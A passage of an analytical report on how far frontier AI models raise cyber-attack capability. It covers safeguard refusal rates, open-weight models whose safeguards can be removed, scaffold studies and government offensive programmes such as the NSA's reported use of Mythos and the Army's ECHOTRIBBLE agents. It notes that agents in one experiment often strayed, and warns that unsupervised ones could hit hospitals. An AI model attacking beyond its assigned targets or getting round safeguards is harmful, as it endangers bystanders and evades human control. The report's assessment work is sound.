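In June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic now restricted what people could ask the model to do, rather than who could use it, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

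Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. Some earlier comparisons made the two look equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to full marks.

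The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and more searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

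The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models continue long-term trends and aren't a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast of scores on a software engineering test, which turned out roughly right. This is a reasonable argument about programming, but models can improve faster than the trend at building exploits even while their programming scores stay on trend, and Epoch AI measured exploit-building more directly.

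Being 7 months ahead of a trend also doesn't guarantee a 7-month lead over competitors, who may beat the trend themselves. The Decoder reported that by July, three months after Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

OpenAI took less time than Anthropic to move from restricted to general access. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The company relied on safeguards to keep the model's hacking ability from the public. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses more kinds of request from accounts considered risky. For GPT-6.2, approved security professionals can apply for a version that refuses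 less. An expert and a novice who pay for the same model may therefore get quite different help from it.

### Open-weight models

Safeguards work best on a model that its developer runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, and the developer can't withdraw it later. For a would-be attacker with no special access, the important date may be when an open-weight model catches up with the leading developer-run models.

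UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The institute therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the range comparison less, because there are few ranges and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or persistence.

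The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks with a five-month lag, but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones". A full-length range run cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. Safeguards barely hindered testing of the open-weight models.

Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open-weight model, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK institute and its American counterpart, found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But it averaged 17 steps, closer to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was five months old. The estimated lag therefore depends on whether one compares best or average runs, and an attacker who can afford many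 attempts may care more about the best.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that closed models are ahead mainly in carrying out long operations reliably, including recovering from setbacks, and less in basic security knowledge. Long operations matter more when attacking a well-protected company than a neglected server.

A lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. That is an extrapolation from a few models, and UK AISI warns that the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat jumps as large as those of April 2026. These developers may also depend on the models they are trying to match. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, of "distilling" Anthropic's work, which means training a model on another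 model's outputs. If distillation explains much of the catching up, restricting access to a model could slow developers who train on its outputs as well as people who want to use it.

Amateurs may also be able to download a model that they can't run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most amateurs would have to rent access. Needing to rent doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. In November 2026, the NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

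### What a lead in months is worth

The shrinking lag suggests that the gap in ability is closing, but that depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of T₀ × 2^(t/d), and the followers reach every level L months later. The followers' horizon is then T₀ × 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing the first by the second gives

lead as a ratio = 2^(L/d).

The ratio between the leader's and the follower's task lengths depends only on the lag and the doubling time, because the starting point and the date cancel out. With a six-month lag, the leader can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower's if the doubling time is 8 months, and 2.4 times as long if it is 4.7 months. The last column below uses a hypothetical doubling time of 3 months, since the newest models have beaten the 4.7-month trend.

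| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4.0 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 10 months | 2.4 times | 4.4 times | 10.1 times |

It is therefore hard to tell whether open-weight models narrowed the gap in ability. If the doubling time was 8 months in 2025 and 4.7 months in 2026, the old lag of 6 to 10 months meant an ability ratio of 1.7–2.4, and the new lag of 4 to 7 months means a ratio of 1.8–2.8. The gap in ability would then have grown slightly even though the lag got shorter. But UK AISI's later estimate applies the 4.7-month rate to the whole period since late 2024, in which case the ratio would have fallen from 2.4–4.4 to 1.8–2.8. If progress has sped up again since April 2026, the ratio could be back where it started.

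The same calculation applies to a government team that gets a restricted model before everyone else. A fixed six-month head start becomes more valuable as progress speeds up.

The ratio of task lengths doesn't measure the difference in damage, though. Once the follower's model can break into a badly patched firm, a better model makes little difference to that firm. The ratio matters for targets that only the leader's model can break into. Defenders may care more about the lag in months, because that is how long they have to fix the flaws the restricted model has found.

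### What unreleased models can do

Public tests can't measure models that companies haven't released, and some of those are evidently well ahead. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data such as passwords and payments secret. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, organisations may have to replace the method altogether, unlike with an ordinary software flaw. The weaknesses don't affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

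The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They haven't named the algorithms or explained how much of the work their own researchers did, so outsiders can't tell how close a novice with the same model would come to the same result. Outsiders also can't tell how practical an attack would be. Still, finding a new weakness in widely used cryptography is work for top specialists, and none of UK AISI's ranges tests anything like it.

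For now this knowledge widens the gap at the top, because only two companies and the governments they have briefed have it. How long that lasts depends on other laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI note that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a third discovery is more likely given that both companies found weaknesses within months. The two companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but have brought the deadline forward to the first half of 2027.

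## Competitions and comparisons that show what specialist engineering adds

Experts can stay ahead of novices by building better software around a model that anyone can buy. Most published results don't show how much this software adds, because a team that announces a new purpose-built agent has often switched to a newer model too.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The biggest public test of this kind of engineering was the AI Cyber Challenge, a defensive competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Expert teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits (2025), says the rules prohibited human interaction.

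*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The scored tasks came from 24 real software projects and contained 63 flaws, most of which the organisers had written. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models. A correct repair earned three to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned one or two. Faster answers earned more, and inaccurate teams lost points.

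Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the finalists' total spending on computing and models in the final at $359,000, or about $152 per success. A success could be proof of a flaw, a repair, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a report linking these. The figures exclude the cost of building the systems. DARPA (2024) promised $29.5 million in prizes over the whole competition, about 80 times that spending. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for their results in the final.

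Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung, won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to stability. Two strong systems stopped scoring partway through, probably after one very large project filled their disks, and another never recovered after running out of memory. The researchers think a system using only fairly ordinary techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept working. Team Atlanta also wrote that the contest required "extreme engineering reliability".

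Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, said in a podcast from the open-source security group OpenSSF (2026) that it was "extremely hard to say" which of the team's techniques mattered most.

### Whether general models have caught up

Zhang and colleagues also tried Claude Code on the competition's flaws, using a model that had been available to the finalists. They gave it proof of each flaw and asked for a repair. It correctly repaired 33 of the 63, for about $120 in model usage. Team Atlanta earned 171 points for repairs, at no more than six points each, so it made at least 29 correct repairs, a similar number. But its system had a much harder job, because it also had to find the flaws and manage dozens of tasks at once.

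The purpose-built systems' repairs were also more reliable. Among repairs that had passed every automatic test, experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's, compared with 16% and 21% for the top two teams' systems. Together, the finalists repaired 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor a simple repair agent could repair.

In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (March 2026), Xu, Sheng and colleagues retested automated patching on 19 of the software flaws from the competition. Claude Code, a general agent, repaired 16, while the best specialised design repaired 13. Claude Code used far more tokens, and the two ran on different models, so some of its lead may come from the model. The specialised designs were the researchers' own versions of what the finalists had built, and did not have two years of work by a large team behind them.

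General agents have therefore matched specialised designs at repairing a flaw that someone has already found. The evidence is less direct for finding flaws, which is closer to what an attacker does. The Frontier Model Forum notes that researchers at UC Berkeley used the general models available in spring 2025 to find 15 zero-days, close to the finalists' total. But a find is useful only if someone can tell it from a false alarm. Justin Cappos, who helped develop the competition's format, said in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that AI tools had done better than he expected, but he described many AI-written bug reports as "a lot of junk".

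Running a current general agent through the whole final would be a better test. Models have improved so much since August 2025 that the agent would probably find and repair many of the flaws. It would still have to run for six days without breaking down, which several expert teams failed to do.

### NeuroGrid

Human teams with and without AI agents competed on the same tasks in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest in November 2025. The organiser, the training company Hack The Box, published the results in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, which compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. It counts only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. People supervised the agents, so no team was fully autonomous.

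The AI teams had a higher solve rate than the human-only teams at every level of difficulty. Their rate was 42.6% on "very easy" challenges, compared with 19.1% for the human-only teams, and 20.1% on "easy" ones, compared with 5.9%. It was 3.89 times the human rate on medium challenges and 2.97 times on hard ones. There were three challenges that no AI team solved.

A few solves can change the ratios for harder challenges a lot. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate for each challenge, then averaged the results, so a challenge that few human teams solved can have a large effect on the average. For example, if 0.5% of human teams solved a challenge (an invented figure), one more success among 120 AI teams would raise their solve rate by 0.83 percentage points and add 1.7 to that challenge's ratio.

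The advantage also depends on which teams are compared:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% of each group | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

Teams chose whether to bring an agent, so the apparent skill-levelling may partly reflect who made that choice. People who connected an agent were probably more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, while the much larger human-only group may have included many casual entrants. When Hack The Box counted only teams that had solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% for teams with agents and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7. Human-only teams that solved nothing therefore probably account for much of the overall ratio of 3.2.

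A 2026 contest supports this suspicion. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* observes that the people who brought AI help were those who needed it least. Hack The Box says the association doesn't prove that the agents caused the better results.

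The best human-only team in NeuroGrid solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. This comparison slightly favours the humans, since the best of 958 teams is likely to be more exceptional than the best of 120. The top 5% of AI teams, which is only about six teams, solved challenges about four times as fast as the top human-only teams, so speed may have been the main benefit for the strongest entrants. The effect on speed across all teams is unclear. Hack The Box says the AI teams were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average.

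### The same model in different scaffolds

A fairer way to measure what the builders add is to keep the model the same and change only the scaffold. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran a general coding agent on 104 practice web applications and compared its scores with the published scores of two purpose-built agents that used the same or nearly the same model. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, tested one model in five scaffolds on the same 33 capture-the-flag challenges.

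Other comparisons concern defensive work. *ExploreRepair* (2026) and *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on repairing flaws, and *Cyber Model Arena*, from the security company Wiz, covers a mix of security tasks.

| Comparison | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% | 9.6 |
| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% | 5.2 |
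| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | alias2-mini | 21.2% | 45.5% | 24.2 |
| *ExploreRepair* | GPT-5.6-Luna | 30.2% | 32.5% | 2.3 |
| *ExploreRepair* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.3% | 57.4% | 4.1 |
| *SecProbe* | GLM-5.3 | 26.9% | 28.3% | 1.4 |
| Wiz | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 47.0% | 2.3 |

The purpose-built agent scored higher in the first two rows. The 9.6-point advantage is about ten of the 104 challenges. But when Dhakal and colleagues ran the general agent twice, 22 challenges were solved in one run but not the other, so an advantage of ten could be partly luck. They also had to repair about 40 of the practice applications, so the purpose-built agents may have faced slightly different versions.

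General coding agents also differ from each other. With GPT-5, three of them averaged 50%, 53% and 67% on these challenges, so the choice of general agent made more difference than moving from the best of them to a purpose-built one. The best was OpenAI's own coding agent, which may suit an OpenAI model better than the others do.

The 24-point spread in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' test is much larger, but it isn't evidence that designing a scaffold for hacking helps. The two best scaffolds came from general coding products, and the worst was the hacking framework Cybersecurity AI, which ran under a tighter spending limit. Several scaffolds combined solved 19 challenges, compared with 15 for the best single one. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model and sells this kind of tool. They chose a mid-level model because a leading one would have solved the easier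 challenges in any scaffold and hidden the differences.

Research on ordinary programming also finds that the choice of scaffold has a small effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task itself 32%. All three models were strong open-weight models, so the choice of model would probably have mattered more with a wider range.

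The choice of scaffold can affect cost much more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved success rates by 0 to 8 points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. As a hypothetical example, if an attack cost 50 cents with one scaffold and $20 with another, the difference would hardly matter to an amateur attacking one company, but a criminal group attacking 10,000 would pay $200,000 instead of $5,000. Good engineering may therefore reduce the cost per victim more than it raises the chance of breaking into each one.

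### Buying more attempts

An attacker without a good scaffold can sometimes get similar results by spending more. In Dhakal and colleagues' study, the general agent with GPT-5 solved 67.3% of the challenges in an average run, but 77.9% in at least one of two runs. That is slightly more than the purpose-built agent solved. Two runs cost about $55 and the purpose-built agent cost $21, so the engineering saved about $34 across 104 challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that a larger computing budget improved some models' results on capture-the-flag challenges. Removing the token cap improved GPT-5.5's results in UK AISI's tests.

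Retrying is more useful in a practice exercise than in a real attack. An agent can fail a capture-the-flag challenge without consequence, and finding the hidden text confirms success. On a monitored network, every failed attempt is another chance for someone to notice. Succeeding on the first try therefore matters more in a real attack, so purpose-built agents may have a larger advantage against hardened targets than these tests show.

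### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government, argues that tests of models alone understate the danger. In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published in August, it ranks 18 American and Chinese models on what it calls the Cyber Weapon Index. The models had no scaffold beyond the ability to issue commands one at a time. Each model's index is

(score for finding flaws + score for progress through a network) / 2.

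Claude Mythos scored 80, and the runner-up, Grok-4.5, scored 49. Mythos was the only model to complete the attack from outside the network without a stolen login. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for progress through the network, for a rounded index of 13.

Booz Allen found that a scaffold let Sonnet rival Mythos, and concludes that the scaffold can matter as much as the model, or more. But it gives no score for Sonnet with the scaffold, and the index formula suggests that the improvement was mostly in getting through the network. If the scaffold had raised Sonnet's network score to a perfect 100 and left its flaw-finding score at 0, its index would have been only 50. To equal Mythos's index of 80, Sonnet would also have needed a flaw-finding score of at least 60, and no model except Mythos scored above 43.

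The models differed most in their ability to find flaws. Most leading models did very well on a flaw that Booz Allen had planted in a small program. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. A scaffold may help a weaker model keep track of a long attack without giving it the understanding needed to find a difficult zero-day.

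Booz Allen has a commercial interest in its conclusions. It recommends that the United States "aggressively develop" AI for both attack and defence, and it could be paid to do that work. The test still deserves consideration because it scored models from network records rather than from their own accounts of what they had done. But the claim about scaffolds rests on an unpublished score, so it needs independent testing more than the ranking does.

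### What happens as models improve

The evidence supports two readings. Better models may make scaffolds unnecessary, because the models can do work that builders used to do for them, and this would narrow the gap between expert teams and novices. Or experts may put each new model into their scaffolds and stay ahead, which could leave the gap as it is or widen it.

The best evidence that specialist engineering adds a lot is a study that Anthropic described in June 2025. With a special toolkit, models of the time fully compromised five of ten simulated networks and partly compromised four more, but without it they failed almost completely. Anthropic later found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard tools, so the toolkit was no longer always necessary.

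Dhakal and colleagues similarly found that the same general agent solved 67% of the challenges with GPT-5, 80% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5. A purpose-built agent had solved 91% with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The security training organisation SANS likewise argues that teams with good scaffolds could already do much of what Mythos does, and that the change is "how little engineering it now takes".

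But a general agent with a new model should be compared with a purpose-built agent that has the new model too. Dhakal and colleagues have no such comparison for GPT-5.5. For the two older models, the purpose-built agents' advantage fell from 9.6 points to 5.2, which looks like support for the first reading. Much of that fall may come from the scale, though, because the general agent had fewer challenges left to fail. If C is the general agent's score and P is the purpose-built agent's, the share of failures that the specialist engineering removed is

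(P − C) / (100 − C).

This gives 9.6/32.7, or 29%, with GPT-5, and 5.2/20.2, or 26%, with GPT-5.2. By this measure, the engineering was nearly as useful with the better model. The two purpose-built agents were different systems, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they show that a shrinking difference in points is weak evidence that scaffolds are becoming useless.

One of those purpose-built agents also improved from 85% with GPT-5.2 to 91% with Claude Opus 4.5, as the second reading predicts. Evidence from practice supports that reading too. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors consistently got the best results when they paired models with experienced researchers. Data on banned accounts suggest that skilled attackers still value this engineering, since orchestration distinguishes the high-risk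 accounts.

The first reading seems right for short, self-contained tasks, where a novice with a good general agent now gets most of what a purpose-built agent would provide. The second is more plausible for long operations, where reliability matters and failed attempts have consequences. Few published comparisons test those conditions, so any estimate of the experts' remaining advantage there is mostly a guess.

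Novices can also get the experts' scaffolds. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, and Booz Allen says the engineering that helps weaker models is inexpensive and widely available. But the published systems aren't easy to use. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists ran theirs on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, and that the systems still need to be adapted to run on an ordinary developer's computer.

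## Government programmes on the public record

Governments don't publish test results for their hacking teams, so outsiders have to judge them by budgets, contracts, officials' statements and leaks. These sources are good evidence of what a government wants, what it will pay, which models it can get and what the law lets it do, but poor evidence of whether the tools work. A budget request, for example, describes a plan and is written by people seeking money for it. The US military must request its funding from Congress largely in public, so it is comparatively easy to examine.

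### Cyber Command's AI budget

US Cyber Command attacks and defends computer networks for the American military. For fiscal 2026 it requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations", its first dedicated spending on AI. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it requested $138 million, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026).

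Other military requests help put this in proportion. Two of the figures below come from HigherGov's budget database, under *Distributed Cyber Warfare Operations* and *Cyber Operations Technology Support*. The totals come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* and SamSearch's *DoD Proposes $1.5 Trillion Budget with Major Cybersecurity Funding Increase*.

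| Request | Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command, "AI for Cyber Operations" | 2026 | $5 million |
| Cyber Command, "AI for Cyber Operations" | 2027 | $138 million |
| Air Force, development of offensive cyber tools | 2026 | $31.2 million |
| Cyber Command, cyber weapons, tools and infrastructure | 2026 | $903 million |
| All military cyber activities | 2026 | about $15.1 billion |
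| All military cyber activities | 2027 | nearly $20.5 billion |

The AI programme's $138 million is less than 1% of what the military wants to spend on cyber activities in 2027. On RAND's scale of attackers, an operation by a hundred specialists costs up to $10 million. At that price, the programme's budget would pay for about fourteen, while a top nation can run more than 100 a year. The same money would buy about 800,000 typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on UK AISI's hardest range, at $168 each, so the price of running a model evidently doesn't limit a government. Cyber Command plans to spend much of the money on supporting the use of models, including AI task forces across the command, staff training and access to language models on networks at several levels of secrecy.

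The work is also older than the increase from $5 million to $138 million suggests. MeriTalk reports that the first $5 million came from Cyber Command's operations and maintenance budget, and the command had already set up an AI task force in 2024. The command expects the programme's budget to fall to $124 million in 2028 and about $50 million a year after that. This may be because most of the cost is for setup, or because other budgets will fund the work later.

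Cyber Command lists four purposes for the money: intelligence, offence, defence and shared foundations such as model training. For offence, it wants AI to help choose targets and plan missions, to "increase operational throughput", which Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. Under shared foundations, it also plans to adopt agent software. The published plans are mostly about making human operators faster, and don't describe an agent that breaks into networks on its own. However, a secret programme to build one wouldn't necessarily appear in a public budget.

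General Joshua Rudd, who leads Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, went further than the budget. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), his written testimony to a Senate committee in April, he said that AI was already improving the command's work in "exploitation" and "maneuver", among other areas, and that many of its pilot projects were "having operational impacts today". This is clear official evidence that AI is in operational use, but Rudd gave no examples, and he was addressing legislators who oversee his command.

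Five months later, a command official gave Martin Matishak a less tidy account: "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing." *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) also quotes people who want the new chief AI officer to bring the scattered projects together. Both accounts could be true, since a small improvised project can still help with a real operation. But they don't suggest that Cyber Command had one mature hacking agent in use across its forces.

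### Twenty

Private companies do some of the engineering. Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia, openly sells AI systems for attacking networks, which is rare in an industry that mostly sells defence. Former military hackers and security professionals founded it in autumn 2024. In summer 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). Red Hot Cyber identifies the customer as Cyber Command and mentions a separate $240,000 research contract with the Navy.

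Investors then put $100 million into the company at a $1 billion valuation, Axios reported in June in *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026). In July another investor added $30 million at a $1.2 billion valuation, according to the company's press release, *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises Additional $30M from Khosla Ventures*.

The June valuation was about 80 times the contracts' maximum value of $12.6 million. Twenty's chief executive, Joseph Lin, told Axios that the company worked for the military and the intelligence agencies, but he wouldn't give details. Investors may know of larger contracts or be betting on future ones. Either way, the valuation reflects how much they expect Twenty to sell, which depends on political demand for offensive hacking as well as the quality of its software.

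Twenty's connections are slightly better evidence of quality. The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* reports that In-Q-Tel, an investment fund linked to the CIA, backed the company in 2025 and that its staff include veterans of Cyber Command and the NSA. The fund and these staff are more likely than an ordinary investor to recognise a useful hacking tool, but their involvement doesn't show how Twenty's tools perform against a real target, or even on a cyber range.

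Twenty almost certainly didn't build its own leading model. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and Twenty had raised $138 million by June (coincidentally the same amount as Cyber Command's 2027 request). The company hadn't disclosed what it used instead. A July article summarised in Startup Kit's *The Pentagon Is Using This $1.2 Billion Startup’s AI To Automate Cyberwarfare* says Twenty uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the government is paying for what Twenty's engineers add to models that others can also buy.

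### Mythos at the NSA

The clearest reported case of a state using a restricted model to attack is the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos, the first model to complete UK AISI's corporate range. On 4 June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), the company had placed about six engineers inside the NSA, and two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. The Canary quoted the Financial Times as saying that the engineers were there partly to "customise models for specific applications".

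The report does not show that the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network. Paganini says it is unclear whether the engineers worked on live operations or only set up the model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency first used Mythos on its own systems and then tested Microsoft's for flaws. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) appeared, two days after the report.

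In August the New York Times gave a more cautious account, which Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) summarises. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The two reports are compatible, because finding a weakness in a foreign network is an early step in attacking it, and an agency can take that step as an experiment before deciding whether to go further.

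The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models", though he didn't say which ones the agency already had. An executive order from June lets developers voluntarily give the government qualifying models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Another June directive required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

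By itself, a 30-day lead is not worth much. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a one-month lead lets the leader's model complete tasks

2^(1/4.7) ≈ 1.16

times as long as the follower's. Compared with the public, the lead can be longer. With 30 days on top of the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, it would be about three months and the ratio about 1.6. But the order sets up the early period for testing how well models can hack, and nothing in Defense One's account suggests that the NSA may use them on foreign targets during it. Kosiba's remarks also didn't establish that the scheme was fully running.

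What the NSA can do with a model probably matters more than how early it gets access. Anthropic's engineers are reportedly adapting Mythos to the agency's needs. A novice with a monthly subscription gets no such help, and Anthropic's advanced models come with safeguards on when they are released to the public.

The agency also depends on a company it doesn't control. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on some military uses, and Anthropic sued. Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in a separate dispute over export controls. A novice can also lose access to a model if the developer bans their account, but the government could end its dispute by lifting the controls.

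### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the cyber force, is seeking AI that is closer to an independent attacker. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an October article in The Intercept, describes documents that the command sent to possible contractors. The documents concern ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for AI agents that would find targets in computer networks and "neutralize" them, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. The command told the contractors that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

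Public records confirm that ECHOTRIBBLE exists. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on the website of the innovation centre that helps run it. The centre and the Army held an event in June for 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services. Companies then submitted 65 white papers, five companies presented their ideas, and the Army picked one on 8 October. The centre didn't name the winner, and the contract was still to come.

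Slides from June list a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work, which would put the start in late May. The Army only chose a company in October. If the work still takes six months, the prototype will arrive in April 2027 at the earliest, though the company may already have had much of it ready. In October ECHOTRIBBLE was still a plan with a preferred bidder, and the 65 white papers are better evidence of commercial interest than of working technology.

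The Army's requirements are hard to meet. It wants a tool that works with "minimal human oversight" on contested networks and on networks with no outside connection. UK AISI's test ranges, by contrast, had no security team working against the models. A model that runs in a company's data centre is also of little use to an agent that can't reach the internet, so the Army may need something quite different from the hosted model a novice rents.

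An unsupervised agent can also attack the wrong machine, since even supervised ones often strayed in Yu and colleagues' experiment. David Krueger, a machine learning professor and founder of a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that the Army's plan was "incredibly dangerous" for this kind of reason. For a military unit, the wrong machine might belong to a hospital or a neutral country, and an unnecessary attack could reveal the operation. Army Cyber Command didn't answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

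The agents the command discusses openly are more modest. In April 2026 it set up a team of about a dozen people to build agents that mainly defend the Army's own networks. The agents first run in an isolated test environment, and human operators check their work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, called them "basic" and said that so far none had strayed, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These controls are hard to reconcile with "minimal human oversight" unless the Army expects to loosen them as the agents improve, and Eubank did say it would reduce them step by step.

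Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Army's cyber institute at West Point, conclude in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that current agents fall short of what real operations demand, in both attack and defence. This is their own expert judgement, not the Army's position or a test result, and recent models may already have made part of it out of date. The public may not learn much from official testing either. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the Pentagon's approach to AI, says the department has sharply cut its efforts to test and evaluate major weapons systems.

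### Other governments

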